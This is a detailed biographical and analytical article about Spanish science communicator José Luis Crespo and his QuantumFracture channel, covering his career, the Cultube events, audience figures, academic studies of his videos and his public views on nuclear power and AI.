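# José Luis Crespo and the QuantumFracture channel

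## From physics student to director of a science channel

José Luis Crespo is a Spanish physicist and science communicator. He founded and directs QuantumFracture, a Spanish-language YouTube channel of animated videos, mostly about physics topics such as quantum mechanics, relativity, and the origin and expansion of the universe. The channel had 4 million subscribers on 25 June 2026, according to the *QuantumFracture* page on CreatorDB, a company that tracks online audiences. Crespo has also worked in public outreach at the Institute for Theoretical Physics (IFT) in Madrid, contributed to a science programme on Spanish public television, hosted a podcast and started Cultube, an event where YouTubers who cover science and culture speak in front of an audience.

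The main sources for Crespo's career are interviews he gave in 2018 and 2020, short profiles by institutions that invited him to speak, and a thesis and a journal article from the University of Valladolid. Much of the story therefore comes from Crespo himself or from event organisers.

### Training and the start of the channel

At 14, Crespo came across a documentary on YouTube called *El universo elegante* ("The Elegant Universe"). It was about string theory, an attempt to describe every particle and force as the vibration of tiny strings, and it made him want to learn more physics. He told this story in March 2018 to Jot Down Kids, the children's edition of a Spanish culture magazine, when he was 23 and already had his degree. He said he had chosen physics because he loved it and wanted to learn more, without much idea of where it would take him.

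In December 2020 he gave a slightly different reason. In the English text of *José Luis Crespo* (2020), an interview by Foro Nuclear, the association of Spain's nuclear industry, he attributes his choice of degree to "the idea of spreading knowledge". He then tells the same story about the documentary and adds that no class or teacher had steered him. Read literally, the quoted phrase means that he wanted to be a communicator before he enrolled. That is hard to reconcile with the 2018 interview, and also with his next answer to Foro Nuclear, that he had gone to university to acquire knowledge and, once there, expected to become a researcher. The phrase may be a poor translation. *Divulgación* can mean the work of popularising science, but also the popular science that people watch or read. If he used that word, he may only have meant that popular science had led him to physics, which would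 be consistent with the 2018 interview.

Neither interview names his university or gives the years of the degree.

Crespo told Foro Nuclear that the idea for the channel came from imitation. At 16 or 17 he discovered YouTube's celebrities, and through them the English-language YouTubers who talked about science, of whom he most admired Henry Reich of MinutePhysics. They covered subjects he had never seen in a book or documentary, in a quick and friendly format, and he wondered why nobody was doing it in Spanish. He tried it himself at university. *Divulgación científica eficaz en YouTube y Twitch* (Torres Ortiz, 2021), a master's thesis on Spanish science channels, gives 2012 as the year he joined YouTube. He was 23 in March 2018, so he was at most 18 when he opened the account, around the start of his degree or shortly before it. He learned animation as he went along, first in Flash with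 the help of YouTube tutorials, and later in the professional editing and design programs Premiere and After Effects.

Many names were already taken, so Crespo tried combinations of words until he found one he liked. He chose "Quantum" for the physics and "Fracture" because it sounded strong. He told Foro Nuclear that the phrase means nothing in physics. In 2018 he supposed that "fracture" might also suggest breaking with the usual way of doing things. By then he was already advising people who make science videos in Spanish not to pick an English name. According to Torres Ortiz, he has admitted several times that he would not choose the name again, because it doesn't indicate what the channel covers.

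Crespo gave up the idea of research during his degree. In 2018 he said that he did not like being shut up in a laboratory and wanted to explain science to others. In 2020 he said that he would have been very bad at research. He had not thought about jobs when he enrolled, and uploading videos had been a hobby. He discovered along the way that science communication could be a job, and the hobby gradually became one. In March 2018, when the channel had more than half a million subscribers, he still described it as "almost" a job. Javier Santaolalla, who runs another large Spanish-language physics channel, made the same move much later in his training, after taking a doctorate and working at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

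By mid-2021 Crespo had a team. Torres Ortiz lists Amanda Domínguez as head of production and communication, Pilar Losmozos, José Soto and Malu G. Ceca as animators on some of the videos, and a group of freelancers, Tanith Media, for production, post-production and marketing. Having help was usual among the six Spanish science channels she compared, and only two presenters did everything alone. QuantumFracture was the only one of the six to use YouTube's own monthly paid memberships, and it also sold educational posters.

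### Work outside the channel

In November 2018, the exact sciences faculty of the National University of La Plata in Argentina introduced Crespo on its web page *Quantum Fracture* as a master's student in science communication. Institutions in Barcelona, San Sebastián and the Madrid area have since introduced him as a physicist without mentioning the master's, so it is unclear whether he finished it.

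His work at the IFT, a joint centre of the Autonomous University of Madrid and Spain's national research council (CSIC), is slightly better documented. *José Luis Crespo (QuantumFracture)*, a profile that Barcelona's centre for contemporary culture (CCCB) updated on 21 May 2019, lists him as a member of the institute's outreach staff and credits him with work on *Órbita Laika*, a science programme of the public broadcaster RTVE. *From a phisicist to Youtuber*, the announcement of a talk he gave at the Centro de Astrobiología, a research centre near Madrid, also mentions both, and presents the outreach group as a step between his physics studies and his success on YouTube. Neither institution gives dates for the outreach post or the television work, or describes what he did in them.

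According to Torres Ortiz, Crespo also worked on some smaller projects in the years up to 2021. He appeared in several programmes on Playz, RTVE's online platform for younger viewers, and made animations with various universities. About once a month, he and Ignacio Crespo presented *Crespación en la cocina*, a live programme on Twitch in which they cooked a recipe and explained the science in it. The programme belonged to Scenio, a collective of science communicators, and José Luis Crespo had no Twitch channel of his own.

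He later hosted *Hipermovidas*, a podcast on the subscription platform Podimo, according to Tabakalera, a cultural centre in San Sebastián. The podcast began in December 2023 and had returned for a second season by the following September, according to Podimo's *Hipermovidas ha vuelto* (2024). Its episodes are about whether odd ideas are scientifically possible. The first was about whether an AI could fall in love with a human. In another, about making an object invisible, a physicist who works on molecular nanotechnology explained that radiation would have to pass straight through the object, leaving the observer nothing to see. Guests in the first season included the string theorist Ángel Uranga and the comedian Goyo Jiménez. In the second season, the podcast discussed the science behind the Taylor Swift phenomenon.

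Crespo also gives public talks. He took part in Jot Down Ciencia, a science event, in 2017, and recalled that many of his subscribers came to see him. He gave a lecture called "5 cosas que deberías saber sobre el cosmos" ("5 things you should know about the cosmos") at the Museum of Human Evolution in Burgos, which organised it with the science culture unit of the Universidad de Burgos and with support from FECYT, the state foundation for science and technology. In his talk at the Centro de Astrobiología, he was to describe his path from physics to YouTube and draw lessons from it for scientific institutions that want to reach the public. The announcement is undated but credits him with more than 3 million followers, so the talk probably took place after March 2022, when the channel still had fewer.

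In 2021, Torres Ortiz examined what the six channels sold. She found three books by Santaolalla, two by Rocío Vidal of La Gata de Schrödinger and one by Sandra Ortonobes of La Hiperactina, but no books from QuantumFracture, only posters.

### Cultube and the Quantum Challenge

*De youtubers a cultubers* (Buitrago, Martín García and Beltrán-Flandoli, 2022) traces Cultube to an idea Crespo had in 2018. He wanted YouTubers who explained academic subjects to meet in person, feel part of a community and exchange ideas and worries, and he wanted to help people who were thinking of starting a channel. In the Foro Nuclear interview, Crespo gives a more relaxed account and uses "we", saying they wanted a place to tell each other their stories over a beer and to share that with the public.

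The first edition took place on 28 December 2018 at La Casa Encendida, a cultural centre in Madrid. Crespo organised it with the IFT, and the Spanish Association for Science Communication supported it. Ten creators gave ten-minute talks on subjects from neuroscience to art and feminist studies, and the audience asked questions after every third talk. Crespo presented this edition and the next two.

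The science minister, the former astronaut Pedro Duque, opened the second edition on 11 October 2019. He told the audience that it no longer made sense for science communication to come only from universities and specialised centres, because people had stopped looking there, and he announced that state programmes would start to fund communicators who work on the internet. The pandemic prevented an edition in 2020. The third took place on 19 September 2021 on the centre's terrace, with funding from FECYT and CSIC's foundation.

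Buitrago and his colleagues attended all three editions and studied everything the speakers said. They transcribed more than eight hours of recordings into 102 pages of text, which they split into 40 documents: 31 for the participants (including Crespo) and nine for the rounds of questions. They used grounded theory, in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of fixing them in advance. They marked 403 passages with 26 codes, merged overlapping codes to leave 23, and then mapped the links between them.

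The largest group of passages concerned communication. Most speakers thought that YouTube gave ordinary people knowledge they could use, and that a good communicator needed honesty and a passion for the subject. They regarded a new channel as a gain for everyone, whereas people in other media would have seen it as a rival. The next largest group concerned education. Several speakers had heard that teachers show their videos in class, and several thought that schools and universities taught badly. On science, they insisted above all on rigour, which they considered compatible with entertainment. They named pseudoscience and disinformation as the enemy on YouTube. Outside YouTube, they said their main obstacle was the prejudice that a "youtuber" is someone who plays video games for a living.

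Crespo complained that many people still saw YouTubers as children who point a camera at themselves and upload whatever comes out. He wanted people to see them as specialised media outlets rather than lone individuals. At the 2021 edition he was also pleased with YouTube, which he thought had brought disinformation under much better control since the pandemic.

The study is a good record of how these communicators saw their own work, but weak evidence of its effects, because all the material comes from people talking about themselves at an event for fellow communicators. For instance, the claim that teachers use the videos rests on what speakers had heard. Buitrago also supervised Torres Ortiz's thesis, so the two Valladolid works are not fully independent.

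Some of the same people met in Barcelona in 2019 for the Quantum Challenge, in which YouTubers explained quantum physics at the CCCB. The centre lists Crespo, Vidal, CdeCiencia and La Hiperactina for the event. Martí Montferrer, who ran CdeCiencia, was then a geology student at the University of Barcelona and had already written a book, *El Juego del Cosmos*, according to CCCB's *Martí Montferrer (CdeCiencia)*. Vidal and Montferrer had spoken at the first Cultube a few months earlier, and Ortonobes of La Hiperactina spoke at the second that October.

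### Subscribers and views

The channel's growth can be followed through counts that various people wrote down at various times.

| Date | Subscribers | Total views | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | over 500,000 | not given | Jot Down Kids |
| May 2019 | over 1.5 million | over 84 million | CCCB |
| December 2020 | almost 2.5 million | over 160 million | Foro Nuclear |
| June 2021 | 2.67 million | 191 million | Torres Ortiz |
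| March 2022 | 2.89 million | not given | Buitrago and colleagues |
| After December 2023 | over 3.7 million | not given | Tabakalera |
| June 2026 | 4 million | not given | CreatorDB |

Tabakalera's profile is undated, but it mentions *Hipermovidas*, so it must be later than the podcast's first episode. Buitrago and his colleagues list 2.89 million subscribers for March 2022 in their tables for the first two editions of Cultube, but 2.01 million for the same month in the table for the third. The lower figure is a mistake, since Torres Ortiz had already counted 2.67 million nine months earlier, and the study's total of 29,002,100 subscribers for all its channels adds up only with the higher figure.

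Between May 2019 and December 2020 the channel gained about 76 million views, or roughly 4 million a month. The average is rough because the view totals at both dates are round numbers. Judging by the June 2021 count, the pace seems to have risen somewhat after that, perhaps to 5 million a month. Subscriber growth has slowed, from about 650,000 a year between March 2018 and June 2021 to about 260,000 a year in the five years since.

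Crespo does not claim to know why the channel succeeded. He told Foro Nuclear that it probably helped to have better visuals than the average channel and to look for videos that nobody had made yet, but that he had also been lucky to be in the right place at the right time.

These figures measure views and subscriptions, not the number of people who watch. Someone who watches five videos adds five views, while a class of thirty watching one screen adds only one. Some subscribed accounts may belong to people who lost interest years ago, and many people watch without subscribing. The Cultube speakers' combined 29 million subscribers must include many people several times, since anyone who follows QuantumFracture is likely to follow channels like Santaolalla's or Vidal's too.

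In Torres Ortiz's data, QuantumFracture's videos had fewer views than the channel had subscribers. From each of the six channels she studied, she selected the three videos from early 2021 with the best ratio of likes to dislikes. QuantumFracture's three had between 359,000 and 580,000 views by the first week of June, when the channel had 2.67 million subscribers. Even if every view came from a different subscriber, at least three-quarters of subscribers had not watched any given one of these videos. The channel's 181 videos averaged more than a million views each, but older videos have had years to collect views, and a few very popular ones can raise the average considerably.

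Torres Ortiz concluded from the 18 videos she studied that those with the best reactions tend to have fewer views. Her explanation is plausible: YouTube recommends the most-watched videos to people who do not follow the channel and are less inclined to like it. But she chose the videos for their high ratings, and 15 of the 18 score between 99.0 and 99.6 per cent, so there is little variation in approval to compare with views. Likes also indicate enjoyment, and viewers can enjoy a six-minute video on curved spacetime without understanding it.

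## How the videos explain physics, and what studies of them found

### Crespo's account of his method

Crespo told Jot Down Kids in 2018 that exploding stars and objects that could be in two places at once attract people by themselves, so a video only has to present them well and not get lost in technical details. He said physicists care about how to turn such ideas into mathematics, but most people just want a good story, well told. He thought schools should explain Newton's laws as a story too, instead of through equations. Pictures matter most for abstract subjects such as quantum mechanics and the nature of space, which he said would be very hard to explain if he could not put them on a screen.

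In the same interview he told one such story about cosmic inflation, the idea that the very early universe expanded extremely fast. In his version, a kind of engine makes space multiply. When this ends, the engine's energy passes into the particles that now make up everything, and this transfer is the Big Bang. He used no equations, but he added that nobody yet has evidence that it happened this way. He hoped that gravitational waves from that period would one day show whether it did.

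Crespo's model was Henry Reich of MinutePhysics, whom he called the king of science communication for his simple and direct explanations. When Crespo watched Reich's videos, he thought that this was what he wanted to do.

Crespo switched from Flash to Premiere and After Effects, which suited his style better. In December 2020 he told Foro Nuclear that the channel had recently gone from five-minute animations to a 35-minute documentary, which he considered a much more classical format. He said that videos about the universe and quantum physics did best, because the public loves anything "mind-blowing and almost magic". Videos about how Starlink's satellites affect astronomers were also unexpectedly popular.

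### An example: the atomic nucleus

Foro Nuclear also asked Crespo about a recent video called "Atomic nuclei are not like that". Most drawings show the protons and neutrons in a nucleus as little balls stuck together. Crespo answered that these particles are quantum objects without a definite position or speed. He suggested picturing each one as a small cloud that reflects the probability of finding the particle. The clouds combine to form the nucleus, which is more like a fluid than a pile of balls.

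He gave no numbers in the interview, but a short calculation shows what is wrong with the balls. According to the uncertainty principle, the spread in a particle's position (Δx) and the spread in its momentum (Δp) cannot both be as small as one likes:

Δx × Δp ≥ ħ/2

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, a fixed number of nature. Suppose that a nucleus confines a proton to about 2 femtometres (a femtometre, or fm, is a millionth of a billionth of a metre). Physicists usually give momentum at this scale in MeV/c, where an MeV is a million electronvolts of energy and c is the speed of light. In these units ħ is about 197 MeV·fm/c, so:

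Δp ≥ 197 / (2 × 2) ≈ 49 MeV/c

A proton has a mass of 938 MeV/c². Dividing the momentum by the mass gives a minimum spread in speed of about 5 per cent of the speed of light, or nearly 16,000 kilometres per second. A proton with a whole atom to move in would have about 50,000 times as much room, and the minimum spread would drop to some 300 metres per second.

Balls stuck together would have fixed positions and would not move relative to each other. Their spreads in position and momentum would then both be close to zero, which the uncertainty principle forbids. The cloud picture avoids this mistake and also shows that the particles have no sharp borders between them. Neighbours in a nucleus are about 2 femtometres apart, so clouds of that width overlap.

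Crespo said that a particle's position and speed are both undefined, but a drawing of a cloud shows only where the particle might be, not how fast it might be moving. The 5 per cent is also only a minimum. Many protons and neutrons in heavy nuclei move several times faster, because the exclusion principle, another quantum rule, prevents identical particles from sharing the same state. Crespo's statement that a particle can be in different places at the same time is common shorthand, but "undefined" is closer to the theory, since a measurement of position always finds the particle in one place.

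The most important omission from Crespo's answer is the strong force, which holds the nucleus together. Without it, particles moving at such speeds would fly apart, and protons also repel each other electrically. According to material from Crespo's former workplace, IFT UAM-CSIC (2021), the strong force attracts protons and neutrons to each other over a range of about 1.5 femtometres. This attraction more than makes up for the repulsion and the energy of motion, so the nucleus has less mass than its parts. Crespo was answering a question about what nuclei are like, so it was reasonable to leave this out, but someone who knows only the cloud picture cannot explain why the cloud does not disperse.

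### What content analyses found

Studies of science on YouTube often include QuantumFracture. Macho Reyes and Bermúdez Vázquez (2020), in *La comunicación de la ciencia en YouTube España*, list it among the top ten channels in a search for "ciencia" but report nothing about its videos. Three content analyses do examine the videos.

In *El movimiento youtuber en la divulgación científica española*, Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín (2020) collected figures on 50 Spanish channels between January and July 2020, then watched about 30 videos from each of five whose creators could make a living from their work. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz (2022), in *Influencers de ciencia en YouTube*, analysed the same 18 highly rated videos from early 2021 as Torres Ortiz's thesis, so their article is not an independent test. In *Análisis de contenido de canales en YouTube que promueven la alfabetización científica*,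 Rodríguez Flores, Sánchez Trujillo and Suárez Pizzarello (2024) studied 15 videos, taking the three most-liked science videos from August 2022 to February 2023 on each of five channels. Valderrama-Santomé, Martínez and Rodríguez-Martelo (2026) describe the channel briefly in *Evolución de la divulgación científica*, without systematic coding.

All four studies describe animation as the channel's trademark. Of the six channels that Buitrago and Torres Ortiz studied, only QuantumFracture and Dot CSV, a channel about artificial intelligence, made their own animations and based videos on them. Some QuantumFracture videos were entirely animated, and Crespo's face never appeared. Cartoon characters took his place and gave the explanations a playful, theatrical tone. Valderrama-Santomé and colleagues reported that by 2026 simple white figures appeared in every video and helped make the channel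 recognisable.

The studies differ on how much Crespo himself appears. Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín found that he appeared on screen more from early 2020, after he added someone to his team to work on his image. He hardly appeared in the sampled videos from 2022 and 2023, with one exception. In the 2026 description, he is on camera again, but shows less of his face than Javier Santaolalla does. These samples are too small to establish a trend, and he may have alternated between animated videos and ones he presented.

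Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín found that Crespo put the most interesting part of a video in the first seconds, next to an animated title, and left a question open to keep people watching. A later video about the Andromeda galaxy's future collision with the Milky Way follows this pattern. It opens with three animated possibilities: the galaxies bounce off each other, they merge, or the collision destroys humanity. Crespo reassures his viewers at the end.

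Buitrago and Torres Ortiz found that QuantumFracture was one of the three channels that relied most on metaphors and comparisons. Across the six channels they studied, presenters used more of them when the subject was harder. One video title in their sample, about why quantum mechanics and relativity hate each other, presents a conflict between two theories as a quarrel. In a video from the later sample, about why physicists do not understand the vacuum, Crespo compares the vacuum of cosmology with the emptiness of a room.

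All three content analyses found humour. Crespo acted out short comic scenes to explain difficult ideas, and in the Andromeda video he imagined aliens who look at us and see primates doing funny things. The most elaborate example is *Me he comprado Urano* ("I have bought Uranus"). Crespo walks into an office to register the planet in his name, then turns to a news story about a man from Valdepeñas who had become the owner of 40 asteroids. He travels there to talk to the man, and a legal expert explains why nobody can own an object in space. They also consider, and reject, applying a rule from Roman law that lets people acquire property by possessing it for long enough. The video ends with Crespo ironically confirming his purchase.

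The videos vary in length. The three that Buitrago and Torres Ortiz studied lasted between about six and ten minutes, and Rodríguez Flores and colleagues give a range of 7 to 16 minutes. In 2020, Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín calculated an average of about 13.5 minutes for the five channels they studied. QuantumFracture was above that average, which is surprising because, by Crespo's account, it had only recently moved on from five-minute animations. By 2026 its videos ran to about half an hour.

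Buitrago and Torres Ortiz also counted comments but did not analyse their content. Each of the three QuantumFracture videos in their sample had between 1,000 and 2,000 comments.

### Comparison with university channels

In *Divulgación científica en Youtube*, the same two researchers (Buitrago and Torres-Ortiz, 2022) also compared independent science channels with those of universities and research institutes. They collected figures for 50 independent and 132 institutional channels between February and May 2021, then compared the 20 with the most subscribers in each group. The independent channels averaged 60 million views from 170 videos, or roughly 350,000 per video, while the institutional channels averaged 19 million from almost 3,700, or roughly 5,000 per video.

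The comparison is unfair because universities also use their channels for lectures, ceremonies and entrance exam material, which were never meant for a wide public. The researchers deliberately included these videos in the totals.

The IFT, where Crespo worked, had 603,000 subscribers, more than twice as many as the next institution. Crespo had started making videos for it in 2014, according to Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín, and two of its three most-watched videos were his work. Both date from 2016. One explains string theory in seven minutes, and the other is about what happened before the Big Bang. Buitrago and Torres-Ortiz attribute part of the institute's success to him and recommend that other institutions work with YouTubers. One institute is not enough to prove that this helps, especially as its subjects are popular anyway, but its success does suggest that viewers will watch an institution's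 videos if the videos suit them.

The comparison also shows that the findings depend heavily on which videos researchers choose. QuantumFracture's most-watched video of early 2021, with 1.09 million views, spent almost 26 minutes on why money is worth nothing and whether cryptocurrencies could replace it. The second was a 21-minute game of quantum chess against a grandmaster, and the third was the ten-minute video on quantum mechanics and relativity. These three average about 19 minutes, while the three best-rated videos from the same months average eight. Only the video on quantum mechanics and relativity is in both groups. A study of the most-watched videos would therefore have found longer videos on a wider range of subjects than a study of the best-rated ones, which makes QuantumFracture look like a channel of short physics lessons.

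### Rigour and learning

Many academics worry that entertainment makes the videos less rigorous. Buitrago and Torres-Ortiz list these academics' objections: YouTube videos do not explain concepts, implications and controversies in detail, their language is imprecise, and their images do not always support the science. Buitrago and Torres-Ortiz respond that science YouTubers stay rigorous by giving references viewers can check.

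The evidence for this is weak in QuantumFracture's case. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz found in their content analysis that most of the six presenters named their sources in the video or its description. They mention Santaolalla and Rocío Vidal as exceptions but do not say whether Crespo names his. They also write that content analyses support the rigour of science videos on YouTube, but the work they cite is their own comparison with universities, which covered popularity, titles and presentation but not whether the science was correct.

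Rodríguez Flores and colleagues assessed the quality of the content mainly by checking whether outside sources supported it. For QuantumFracture, their evidence is the legal expert and the visit to the owner of the asteroids. Both come from the Uranus video and support a point about law, so they are of little use in judging the physics in the other two videos.

The same researchers also think that the presenters of the five channels, as a group, impose their own perspective and leave viewers passive, without room to consider other possibilities, even where science has no firm answer yet. This may be less true of the video on the vacuum, which opens with the question of what the biggest unsolved problem in fundamental physics is.

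Researchers disagree about how university teachers see these videos. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz, in both of their articles, cite a 2020 study by Vizcaíno-Verdú and colleagues as evidence that academics distrust science on YouTube. Rodríguez Flores and colleagues cite the same study for medium to high scores on rigour and credibility. Teachers' opinions do not establish whether the videos are factually accurate.

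Crespo cares about accuracy. He told Jot Down Kids that he enjoys the cartoon series *Rick and Morty* but finds its treatment of science terrible. He was more lenient about *Star Wars*, saying that not everything has to be rigorous and that fantasy can make people want to learn how the world really is. He leaves technical detail out of his own videos. This need not make them wrong, but it can mislead viewers when they need the missing detail to understand the rest, as they need the strong force to understand the nucleus.

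None of these studies measured what viewers learned. The researchers examined videos and counted views, likes and comments, but did not survey viewers, test them or hold focus groups. Some of their conclusions go beyond this evidence. Zaragoza Tomás and Roca Marín conclude that a channel's effect on its audience depends on the presenter's image and methods and not on the subject, but the only effect they measured was popularity. Buitrago and Torres Ortiz call YouTube an efficient way to interest young people in science, but they had no data on the ages of the viewers in their sample. To find out whether the cloud picture works, someone would have to ask people what a nucleus is like before they watch the video, and again a few weeks later.

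## His public views on nuclear power and artificial intelligence

### Nuclear power

On 15 December 2020, Crespo argued for nuclear power in an interview with Foro Nuclear, an industry association with an interest in his answer. The association used his most striking remark as the headline, "Not using nuclear power seems a bit suicidal".

In a brief argument, he said that the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate research, describes various pathways for cutting emissions to zero, some with nuclear power and some without. His personal opinion was that "we" should use more of it to make the transition, and that the world can look at the disadvantages of nuclear power once it has dealt with fossil fuels.

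His summary of the IPCC was roughly right. Nuclear power supplies a larger share of electricity by 2050 in most of the pathways in the panel's 2018 report on limiting warming to 1.5 °C. Its share falls in some pathways, and some use no nuclear power by the end of the century.

But if the world can reach zero emissions without nuclear power, it is hard to see why giving it up would be suicidal. One possible answer is that the pathways without nuclear power are calculations that depend on other things going well, such as a very fast expansion of wind and solar power or a fall in energy demand. Anyone who doubts that this will happen has a reason to keep every low-carbon source available. Crespo did not make this argument, and the interviewer did not press him. When asked next to recommend a book, exhibition or trip, he chose *La energía nuclear salvará el mundo* ("Nuclear power will save the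 world"), a 2020 book by Alfredo García, who posts online as @OperadorNuclear.

Crespo did not specify which disadvantages could wait. Radioactive waste is perhaps the best candidate, since a country that already has some must find a place for it anyway, and running reactors for a few more years would not add much to the problem. But a later review could not undo the decision to produce more waste.

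Cost and building time cannot be left for later, because they determine whether a new reactor helps with the energy transition at all. Europe's recent record is poor. Olkiluoto 3 in Finland, begun in 2005 and due in 2009, started regular production only in 2023. Flamanville 3 in France, a reactor of the same type, was due in 2012 at a cost of €3.3 billion. It first supplied the grid in December 2024, by which time its owner's cost estimate had risen to about €13 billion before interest. Money spent on such a project cannot pay for wind and solar farms, which can start replacing fossil fuels within a few years.

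Defenders of nuclear power reply that these were the first European reactors of a new design, and that the companies had little recent practice. A South Korean company built four reactors at Barakah in the United Arab Emirates in eight to nine years each. Defenders also point out that reactors run in any weather, whereas a grid that depends on wind and sun needs storage or backup. Comparing only building costs leaves that out. This is a fair point about cost, but eight years is still a long time if the aim is to cut emissions quickly.

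The objection is much weaker against reactors that already exist. Spain had seven when Crespo gave the interview, and they produced about a fifth of its electricity. Under a timetable agreed in 2019, all of them were to close between 2027 and 2035. A typical one has a capacity of about 1 gigawatt. If it runs 90 per cent of the time, it produces:

1 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 7,900 GWh a year

A modern gas plant emits roughly 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide per GWh, so replacing the reactor's output with gas would raise emissions by about 3 million tonnes a year. Replacing it with new wind and solar farms would hardly raise emissions, but those farms could otherwise have displaced gas. The repairs and safety upgrades needed to keep an old reactor open also cost money, though usually far less than building a new one.

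Crespo's argument is therefore much stronger if he meant Spain should keep its reactors than if he meant it should build more. "Not using" nuclear power fits the first reading, while making "more use" of it could mean either. He did not mention Spain's timetable or any particular plant.

Crespo said that nuclear power could help greatly against climate change and that the channel was very interested in correcting prejudices and misunderstandings about it, but he didn't name any. At the time, QuantumFracture had covered other parts of nuclear physics, such as the structure of the nucleus, but had no in-depth video on nuclear power. When Foro Nuclear asked whether he had ever pictured himself working at a nuclear plant, he said no, mainly because nobody had told him it was possible. He thought universities should tell physics students more about the jobs open to them.

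### Artificial intelligence

Crespo has covered AI at least twice, in a video and on his podcast, but the written accounts of both describe the topics he discussed rather than his opinions.

The video, "El Algoritmo de YouTube YA NO EXISTE | Redes Neuronales" ("YouTube's algorithm NO LONGER EXISTS | Neural networks"), came out on 25 December 2017. It is about the system that chooses which videos YouTube recommends. *Vídeos para las redes neuronales* (Morillo Najarro, 2023) is an anthropological study of how YouTubers deal with this system. According to the study, YouTube recommended videos by defined criteria until 2016, and many YouTubers tried to work out these criteria to gain an advantage over the rest. Crespo called this knowledge the "Santo Grial" (Holy Grail), the only phrase for which the study cites the video.

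YouTube then switched to neural networks. A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's results. The network adjusts the rules for these transformations during training until its outputs fit the examples it receives, so programmers do not write the rules one by one.

According to Morillo Najarro, who relies on a 2016 paper by YouTube's engineers, two networks produce the recommendations. The first uses a person's viewing history to select a small set of videos that might interest them. The second scores each one based on features of both the viewer and the video, and the scores determine their order. For someone who has watched several videos about black holes, the first network might select a few hundred videos on space and physics, and the second might put a short new one at the top because this viewer usually finishes short videos.

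This helps explain Crespo's title. A YouTuber could hope to discover a fixed rule, for example that longer videos rank higher. In a trained network, the effect of a video's length may depend on the viewer and many other features, and it can change when the network is retrained, so there is no longer a short list of criteria to find. Taken literally, though, the title is wrong, because a neural network is itself an algorithm. A computer follows exact steps to get from the viewing history to the scores.

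Morillo Najarro hypothesizes that the networks push YouTubers to adopt YouTube's business model, which turns their videos into offerings to the system. He does not attribute this criticism to Crespo. Calling something a Holy Grail shows only that people want it badly.

Six years later, Crespo's podcast *Hipermovidas* opened with the more speculative question of whether an AI could fall in love with a human. According to Podimo, the starting point was the growing presence of technology in daily life.

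The answer depends on what counts as love. A chatbot can already write a convincing declaration of love, because it has learned from a great deal of human writing, but scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything. Podimo does not report whether the episode was about expressing love or feeling it, or what Crespo and his guests concluded.

Crespo's choice of topic is not evidence that he believes such a thing could happen. The same season used string theory to discuss whether a completely flat Earth could exist, and that doesn't suggest he thinks the Earth is flat.
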